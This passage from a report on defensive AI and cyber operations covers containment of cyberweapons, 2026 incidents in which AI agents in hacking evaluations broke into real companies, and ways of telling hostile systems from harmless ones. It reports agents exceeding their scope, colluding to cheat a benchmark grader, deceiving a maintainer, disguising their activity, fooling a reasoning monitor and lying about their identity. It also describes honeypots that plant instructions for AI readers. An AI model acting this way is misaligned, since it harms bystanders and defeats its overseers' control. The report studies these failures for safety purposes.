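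One proposal for protecting bystanders is to put a machine-readable label on hospitals' computers, like a red cross on a roof, and design cyberweapons to avoid computers that carry it. But an army or a rogue AI could put the same label on its own computers.

Containment depends on knowing what else relies on the target. Suppose a country's foreign ministry and health ministry share an email server. An attack on the foreign ministry's email would also cut off the health ministry's, and an attacker who did not know the server was shared could not monitor that damage. Partly damaging a server can be worse than destroying it, because other computers usually detect that a server is gone but may keep using corrupted data from one that still responds. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* says that the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually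 matter more than the direct ones, while the reverse is true of physical attacks.

The way a weapon spreads can also break the containment condition. The Morris worm of 1988 had no destructive payload, but it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and its copies used so much computing power that many machines became unusable. Welchia failed in much the same way in 2003. Stuxnet met the containment condition, partly because its makers had good reason to keep its spread slow and unnoticed.

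### Clean-ups with a court's permission

A more encouraging case is the removal of PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal information. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI deleted it from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine court warrants. The first dated from August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Most owners did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

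PlugX received commands from a server, and by July 2024 French police had taken over that infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. The FBI therefore did not have to break into each machine or fight for control of it. The French security company Sekoia had discovered that PlugX had a self-delete command. The FBI tested the command, found that it did not affect the computers' normal functions, and sent it out. Only computers running PlugX would carry out the command, so targets were selected almost automatically.

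Sekoia took similar care abroad by letting each country's authorities decide whether to remove the malware. The authorities had to list the networks Sekoia could clean, because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another, as The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries* explains. Ten countries went ahead, sending 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

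PlugX also spreads on USB drives, and Sekoia's method could clean only those plugged in at the time, so an old drive might reinfect a computer. The claim that nothing else was harmed comes from the agencies that ran the operation. Still, they deleted a hostile program from thousands of other people's computers without any reported damage, which is close to what people hope a defensive AI could do.

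Microsoft also had a court's permission when it seized 22 or 23 domain names from the company No-IP on 30 June 2014. No-IP lets customers give a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing, which is useful to both home users and criminals. Microsoft planned to block the names criminals used and let all other traffic through. It had a list of more than 18,400 malicious names, according to Krebs on Security (2014), although No-IP could find only about 2,000 of them still in use.

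Instead, some four million names stopped working. For every name on Microsoft's list, more than 200 others went offline. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume of legitimate traffic. Kaspersky's *Gone fubar* put the number of affected customers at over 1.8 million. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that the last of them got their service back after nearly a week. The seizure did hurt its intended targets, disrupting about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups that Kaspersky was tracking.

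The four million figure came from No-IP, which had reason to be angry, but even a tenth of it would be a bad result. Most of the harm came from Microsoft's overloaded servers, which could have happened even if Microsoft had identified every criminal correctly. Microsoft also hadn't warned No-IP, so the people who knew how much traffic to expect could not tell Microsoft.

Both operations had court orders, so the orders do not explain why PlugX went well and No-IP badly. For PlugX, the FBI sent a tested command to the malicious program itself, whereas for No-IP, Microsoft took over a service that millions of other people were using. A defensive AI might face the same choice if a rogue AI rented servers from a cloud company with many customers.

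### What an adaptive opponent changes

The precise operations shared several advantages, to varying degrees. A rogue AI that noticed the attack could take many of them away.

| What helped | Example | What a rogue AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| The target stayed where it was | Stuxnet's centrifuges could not leave Natanz | Move to other machines during the attack |
| The target had distinctive features | PlugX answered to its own command | Change its code, or copy the features of harmless software |
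| The weapon did something simple that its makers had tested | The FBI tried the deletion command beforehand | Alter whatever the test relied on |
| The attacker knew what else depended on the target | The damage at Natanz stayed inside one plant | Settle on machines that other people need |

Weaver and Ellis note that ordinary criminals routinely close the security hole they came in through, so a counter-worm cannot follow them. The PlugX malware included a command to delete itself, but a rogue AI would have every reason to remove such a command.

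A rogue AI might find it harder to disguise its weights, which usually take up many gigabytes. But it could encrypt them in storage, and if it was running a freely available model, thousands of harmless users would have the same file. Finding the weights would then show which model was on the machine but not what it was doing.

The loss of simple, tested code may be the most serious, because the defender would cause much of it. Stuxnet's designers could specify in advance exactly what their weapon should look for. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI must be able to improvise because its opponent adapts, and nobody can test every action it might invent. It may be better at finding a rogue AI than Stuxnet would have been, but its makers would know much less about what else it might hit.

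A defender would still have some advantages on its own network. Before any attack, the accounting firm can find out what its payroll system depends on and rehearse a clean-up on a spare machine, and a rogue AI cannot easily undo that preparation. On a stranger's computer, the defensive AI would have to learn the same things during the fight, from a machine that its opponent might control.

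## What happened when AI agents with hacking abilities were given limited targets?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, all reported cases. The testers meant each agent to attack only its practice target. These incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a defensive AI with harmful capabilities would treat a limit on its targets.

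These agents are an imperfect match for a defensive AI, because none of them was defending anything and they were limited to practice systems rather than hostile ones. If anything, that limit should have been easier to keep, because testers can list the machines in an exercise beforehand, while nobody can list the machines that a rogue AI will reach.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers one evaluation in late July, in which seven models made 122 attempts to break into a cyber range and retrieve hidden data. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, AISI's instructions named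 the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises that the testing company Irregular built.

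The largest attack was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a practice program. The agents escaped their isolated environment. According to OpenAI, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

| | AISI | Irregular's tests of Claude | OpenAI |
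|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Networks to attack and some systems to avoid | No limit on where to look | One flaw in one practice program |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake, though the instructions denied it | Closed until the agents got out |
| Protections missing | Misuse classifiers | Misuse classifiers and the usual monitoring | Misuse classifiers, normal product instructions and automatic review |
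| What ended it | A security alert, after which staff shut everything down within an hour | One agent stopped itself, and the other runs ended without anyone stepping in | Most runs ended for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

The agents failed in all three ways that can break a target rule. Some misjudged what they were attacking, and others knowingly attacked systems that were off limits. Some of the harm also reached people no agent had chosen to attack.

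### Mistaking real companies for practice targets

In Irregular's exercises, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. So when Claude's search for the flag led to real computers, it had some reason to treat them as part of the exercise.

One of the fictional companies happened to share its name with a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its practice target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. An OpenAI model made the same kind of mistake in another of Irregular's tests, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real one.

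Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real. When Anthropic later questioned it at various points in a recorded run, 89% of its answers stated this, but 75% also claimed that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, every answer acknowledged that it did not.

Anthropic then replayed the run from key moments, making small changes. With no change, the model went on to act against the company in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read data rather than altering it. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the figure to zero.

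The model mostly respected a boundary once somebody had pointed it out, but it hardly ever looked for one itself. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. A defensive AI on other people's machines would have to check for limits without being prompted, because the owner of an infected laptop is unlikely to have stated any.

Mythos 5 made a different mistake. It spent most of the run trying to reach its practice target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

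The evidence did not support that conclusion. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the real internet, but it apparently failed to do so when that would have meant giving up its plan.

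After the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target, the model tested at length whether the internet it could see was real. It wrongly concluded that the whole internet was a replica built for the exercise, and broke into strangers' systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop unprompted. It also described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after a much longer study found that biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed as well as the misconfiguration. The research model's decision to stop was also partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions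 in only 5.5% of replays.

The September study added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its practice target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to someone else.

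Anthropic's replays suggest that a working way to end the task would have helped. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This is a simple precaution for a defensive AI too. If it loses track of the intruder in the accounting firm's network, it should be able to report that and stop, instead of having to find something to delete.

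These explanations rely heavily on what the models wrote while working and how they answered questions afterwards. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down. If it did have doubts, its stated belief in the simulation was partly an excuse. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents.

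### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

OpenAI's instructions allowed each agent to use one specified flaw, and the agents understood this, so a mistaken belief about the target does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts from the incident for METR and the research group Redwood Research. They found agents stating plainly that Hugging Face was out of scope, and no agent that had concluded otherwise.

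OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up an improvised message board, and about 700 later joined the attack. During the main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

Their motive was to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues ran an AI classifier on 100 of the agents and found this motive in 97, but did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

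OpenAI was not using such a grader. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat.

A few agents showed some restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

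This is discouraging for proposals that rely on AIs to keep each other in check, such as Bengio's network of defensive AIs, in which the others must oppose any member that goes wrong. Most of these agents joined in instead. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, so AIs from separate laboratories might behave better. But a company running many copies of one defensive AI should not count on them to restrain each other.

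OpenAI missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents probing its network during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents knocked out an internal service in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. It did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

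Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. They caught these agents making errors, so some details about the motives of the agents they were studying may be wrong. The main finding, that the agents under study knew they were out of bounds, is based on explicit statements in many runs.

AISI's case is harder to classify. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Mythos 5 took two unrelated developers to be part of the exercise because of coincidental matches with details in the cyber range. That was a mistake about the target, but when somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It evidently expected the maintainer to object, though it may still have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI's own analysis of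 what the agent believed has had mixed results so far.

The instructions were partly to blame. In a number of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits what happened at OpenAI. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of bounds.

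Anthropic ran two experiments on Mythos 5 that help to distinguish a mistaken belief that the target was simulated from indifference to scope. In the first, it replayed the moment before the model committed to its PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued with the plan stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned the real registry only when it was told unambiguously that it was connected to the live internet, and even then it looked for a simulated registry to attack in 22% of replays.

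In the second experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

These replays started from the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, so they probably overstate how quickly a fresh agent would forget its limits. Still, the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a defensive AI chasing an intruder might work for as long. If its operator stated the scope only at the start, the AI would have taken thousands of actions since then. The operator could repeat the scope before every action, but the agent carried on even then in one replay in ten.

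### Harm to bystanders

Mythos 5's package stayed on PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 computers outside the exercise. The model had not chosen any of them and had no information about their owners. Welchia's author had no control over where that program ran either.

Anthropic believes that all 15 computers belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. That limited the damage, but only by luck, because anyone could have installed the package during that hour. One of the computers leaked its owner's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database, a new target it had gained by accident.

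OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face attack, its agents also used other people's exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and launched parts of the attack from there. A defensive AI that needed to reach a rogue AI quickly might do the same with any badly protected computer along the way.

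Switching off an agent does not undo its effects, and other agents sometimes used what earlier ones had left behind. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts for others to use, and later agents found and used them. In the one run where it misbehaved, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential that another company's agent had left in public. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them on 19 July to regain administrator access to an internal service.

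### Why the counts are not failure rates

Ten of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%) went out of bounds, compared with six of Anthropic's 141,006 (about 0.004%). On these figures, AISI's agents were nearly 2,000 times as likely to go out of bounds, even though Mythos 5 caused incidents in both sets of runs.

The two totals cover different kinds of runs. All of AISI's agents had an open internet connection and a hard task. Anthropic searched every run in which it thought Claude might have been able to get online, and in most of those Claude probably had no way out and no reason to look for one. The OpenAI rate also depends heavily on the denominator. About 700 agents joined the attack, which is a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched but over 90% of those using the message board at the time.

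Comparing models within one evaluation is a little more reliable. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). But AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Because later agents reused what earlier ones had left, one bad run could lead to several more, and the true difference between the models could be much smaller or larger than these percentages.

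These figures don't measure how often a deployed defensive AI would hit the wrong target. Such an AI would normally have more safeguards and fewer impossible tasks, which should lower the rate, but it would also work constantly on the real internet against an opponent trying to provoke mistakes, which should raise it. The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, and METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

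### Would normal safeguards have helped?

The laboratories point out that they had deliberately removed protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) says it had also made its models less likely to refuse hacking requests. But Anthropic's models still had their ordinary safety training, so that training was not enough to prevent the incidents.

Normal protections would probably have improved the results. Anthropic found that the misuse classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, the company's normal coding product and instructions could cut out-of-scope break-ins by more than 99% compared with the sparser instructions that researchers use. OpenAI also found that a second AI, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs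 it checked.

The owner of a defensive AI with harmful capabilities would have to switch off or loosen the misuse classifiers, much as the testers did, because the classifiers would block the AI's legitimate work. The owner could keep the fuller instructions and the reviewing AI.

The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring in a larger deployment. If half of all agents would otherwise break into something off limits, cutting that by a factor of 100 leaves 0.5%, or 50 agents out of 10,000. Even a few such agents could matter if they can communicate with the rest, since a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

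Reviewers can also be misled. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A supervisor that relied on a defensive AI's own explanation of why a target was hostile would have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while the agent is working, reliably caught these behaviours in its tests.

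The other defence is that the instructions were incomplete. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. This is plausible for Opus 4.7, which left the real company alone in every replay where the operator's note forbade access. It is less convincing for AISI's agents, which had a list of networks to attack. It hardly applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they knew the limit and discussed how to get round it. OpenAI has since found that this kind of probing grew more common during the training of the model mainly responsible for that attack, because it sometimes earned a reward.

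### Newer models

By September, Anthropic had two newer models to compare with Mythos 5. It rebuilt the situation as a simulation, with a capture-the-flag task that an agent could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

Anthropic also put the newer models into the original runs just before the harmful step. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays, depending on the incident. Opus 5 held back every time in the PyPI case, about half the time in the case of the company that shared a fictional target's name, and almost never at the point where the research model had begun attacking strangers' systems. The comparison is rough because each model was continuing work another model had started and had only one turn to change course.

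The improvement seems real, and Anthropic attributes some of it to changes in training. But a defensive AI that took a severely harmful action outside its scope in 30% of difficult cases would be unusable, so it matters a lot whether the rate would be similar on real systems.

In the simulated runs, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of those runs may therefore show good judgement rather than recklessness. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet. Anthropic would have to put real systems at risk to test directly whether the newer models would make that mistake.

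## How can a defender tell a hostile system from a harmless one?

The target rule works only if the defensive AI can recognise hostile systems. Whether a system is attempting serious harm depends on its goals and on what it will do next. A defender has to infer both from the files, network traffic and past behaviour it can see. A later section explains why no program can do this reliably for every other program.

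Examining the software may not help. If the rogue AI runs on a freely available model, harmless users have copies with identical weights, and those copies differ from the rogue AI only in their instructions and in what they have done so far. Location can mislead too, because the rogue AI's copies are on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong.

Behaviour is better evidence, but attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect hostile agents to blend in with the AI agents that companies use to run their networks, since both use the same legitimate tools. They list what a detector should establish, including whether an agent or a human is acting, whether the agent is within its authorised limits, whether its behaviour is malicious, and on whose authority it is acting. These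 findings can conflict. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far outside their limits, but they belonged to a company that did not intend to attack anyone.

### When hostile systems are rare

Suppose a defensive AI examines 1,000,000 systems, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile systems and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 99 hostile systems and about 1,000 harmless ones. If it attacked everything it flagged, only about 9% of its targets would be hostile, even though it had classified 99.9% of the systems correctly.

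In general, if a fraction *π* of systems are hostile, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, then:

share of strikes that are correct = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Catching more of the hostile systems hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 100, still only about 9% of its strikes would be correct. For 99% of its strikes to be correct, a detector with 99 correct hits could make only one mistake among the 999,900 harmless systems, which is a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

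A defender can reduce false positives by requiring two separate tests to agree that a system is hostile. If each test wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless systems and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only one harmless system in a million. But their mistakes would probably be related. For example, a nightly backup could set off both an alarm for unusual network traffic and one for unusual disk activity.

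Searching is much more effective where hostile systems are common. Suppose the accounting firm already knows it has an intruder, and 40 of its 400 computers are infected. The original detector would flag about 40 infected computers and, on average, fewer than one healthy one, so 99% of its strikes would be correct. The same detector is therefore good enough for cleaning up a known break-in but far too unreliable for patrolling the internet, which is closer to what a hunter/killer AI would have to do.

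The number of harmless AI agents is also growing. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Human Security that AI-driven internet traffic nearly tripled in 2025. More than 95% of it involved shopping, media or travel. Hostile agents may be multiplying just as fast, but the presence of an AI is already very weak evidence of hostility.

### The Patriot shootdowns

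American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft, had a similar problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The batteries almost certainly stopped all nine missiles.

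Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000, far lower than the detector's in the example. But of the eleven targets, nine were missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that the 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer classified targets by their flight path and other characteristics, and by whether they answered an automatic radio signal called IFF (identification friend or foe). Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were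 so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado did not answer the encrypted IFF signal, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the soldiers had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace, and the codes may have been harder to obtain.

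The soldiers had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the soldiers had followed the rules. In the notation used earlier, the soldiers attacked only what they judged hostile (*A* ⊆ *J*), but they misjudged a harmless aircraft as hostile (*J* ⊄ *H*).

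Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. The soldiers thought they were facing a missile, but with so many friendly aircraft in the air, they needed stronger evidence than a flight path and a missing reply.

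Designers of defensive AIs could easily repeat the mistake of treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend giving legitimate agents that deal with critical infrastructure a cryptographic identifier, which would serve much the same purpose as identification friend or foe (IFF). A defender would have good reason to spare an agent with a valid identifier, unless it was stolen, but the lack of one would not be enough to justify an attack, since many harmless agents would have a broken identifier or none at all.

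In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one. Defensive AIs could similarly mistake each other for enemies, because an AI that probes a network for intruders looks a lot like an intruder.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over a largely automatic system, but friendly fire has continued. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reports another case on 4 December.

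### An opponent that chooses its appearance

Nobody was trying to trick the Patriots into shooting down the Tornado, but a rogue AI could try to deceive a defender, either by making itself look harmless or by making harmless systems look hostile. The table shows how each deception would affect the search of 1,000,000 systems.

| Situation | Hostile systems hit | Harmless systems hit | Share of strikes correct |
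|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| The better detector, when half the hostile systems pass as harmless | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| The better detector, when the opponent frames 1,000 harmless systems | 99 | 1,001 | 9% |

Imitation mostly causes false negatives. The defensive AI still hits few harmless systems, but it leaves half of the hostile ones running, and its owner will be tempted to loosen the criteria. Framing harmless systems causes false positives directly. If the opponent framed one in every thousand, a thousand systems in all, it would cancel the whole benefit of the better detector.

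A hostile system can already imitate a harmless one fairly easily. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program discovered by Google that uses a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour, so a defender who searches for an earlier version of the code will not find it. The researchers also expect hostile agents to keep their activity below the level that sets off alarms, and to vary their methods so much that defenders have no pattern to learn.

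Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), warned in 2014 that attackers could frame someone else. He told Wired that the NSA was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack. It would block the attack, as older programs did, and then counterattack with no human involvement, according to the Wired passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). Snowden objected that somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital" (The Register, *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR*, 2014).

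The evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account. Infowarrior's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* notes that he did not specify whether the program would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious tools on it.

Attackers often launch attacks through computers they have hacked, so the Russian hospital's computer might really be sending the attack. The target rule would then permit deleting the attacker's program but not disabling the computer. If the attacker had instead forged the origin, there would be nothing hostile at the hospital to delete, and any strike there would be wrong.

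### Recognising AI agents by their behaviour

Researchers have tried to identify AI attackers with honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Honeypots remove most of the base-rate problem, because nearly everyone who tries to break into one is an attacker of some kind. Researchers still have to work out which attackers are AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for LLM agents by planting instructions in the text that their decoys displayed. One message told any language model reading it to enter a particular command before continuing. An ordinary attack script would ignore the message, but a curious human might obey it, so they also measured response time. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a human needs longer to read and type.

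In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and only eight looked like the work of an AI agent. In one of the eight, the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a human who had followed the instructions. *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot*, which covers the same project, reports that only one attacker had passed both tests by the time the decoys had recorded 7.6 million attempts.

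By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential AI agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

AI agents made up about one in a million of the attempts. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the attempts would have reported about 8,000 agents in the first three months instead of eight. Nobody knows how many agents the project missed, because an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like an ordinary script. The figures predate the surge in AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026.

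Newer agents do recognise this kind of trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted instructions asking attacking agents to reveal which model they ran on. None did so in 30 runs, and every one identified the text as attempted manipulation. More than half of those whose comments the researchers analysed also concluded that the server was a trap.

The team had more success with a decoy that asked visitors to identify their model as part of the task. In one version, a server offers passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations. To get them, the visitor has to state which model it runs on and write several short documents, such as an operator's log entry and a risk assessment. Software then compares the writing with samples from known models, since each has a characteristic style. On two such decoys, the stated name and the writing style together identified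 the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks. The writing style alone did so in only 36% to 54%, depending on the decoy and on whether the software had already been given examples of that kind of attack.

An attacker can easily fake the name. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the models complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style alone still identified the right model 77% of the time, although in this experiment the software already had samples of every model doing every task.

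The team proposes accepting a stated name only if the defender has writing samples from that model, a rule that raised accuracy to 79%. However, none of the false names in the experiment belonged to a model the defender had samples from. If an attacker used the name of one of those models, the software would accept it and blame the wrong model. A defender could guard against this by always checking the name against the writing, though this would sometimes reject true names.

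Other researchers report higher accuracy in narrower tests. Pasquini and colleagues describe a system called Trace that identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it was choosing among only seven models in one practice scenario. They also cite an attacking agent, Rouxii, that identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% without the list. Honeypots will catch fewer attackers if such lists become common.

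The most important limitation for a defensive AI is that every run in the shibboleth experiments was an attack. The results show how well a defender can tell one attacking model from another, but not how often it would mistake a harmless agent for an attacker. Identifying the model also doesn't reveal what the agent is being used for, since an agent correctly recognised as Claude Opus 5 could belong to a thief, a security tester or a company whose agent has strayed from its task.

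### Who is behind it

Identifying the model also does not show who, if anyone, controls it. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, a fictional cyberattack hijacked vehicles, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Who, if anyone, controlled the attacking system mattered more to the participants than almost anything else.

The roughly 50 participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

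- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The participants thought these responses were mutually exclusive. A rogue AI that framed China could therefore provoke attacks on harmless computers, and might also set the two countries against each other when they most needed to cooperate.

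Participants also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident and whether more were coming. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, which is worrying because that is when they are most likely to be wrong about the target. Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how.

They did find some "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Isolating the wrong data centre could still hurt its customers.

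These games lasted two hours, and about two thirds of the players were analysts rather than current or former officials. The games are better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know than of what a government would do.

### Waiting for a hostile act

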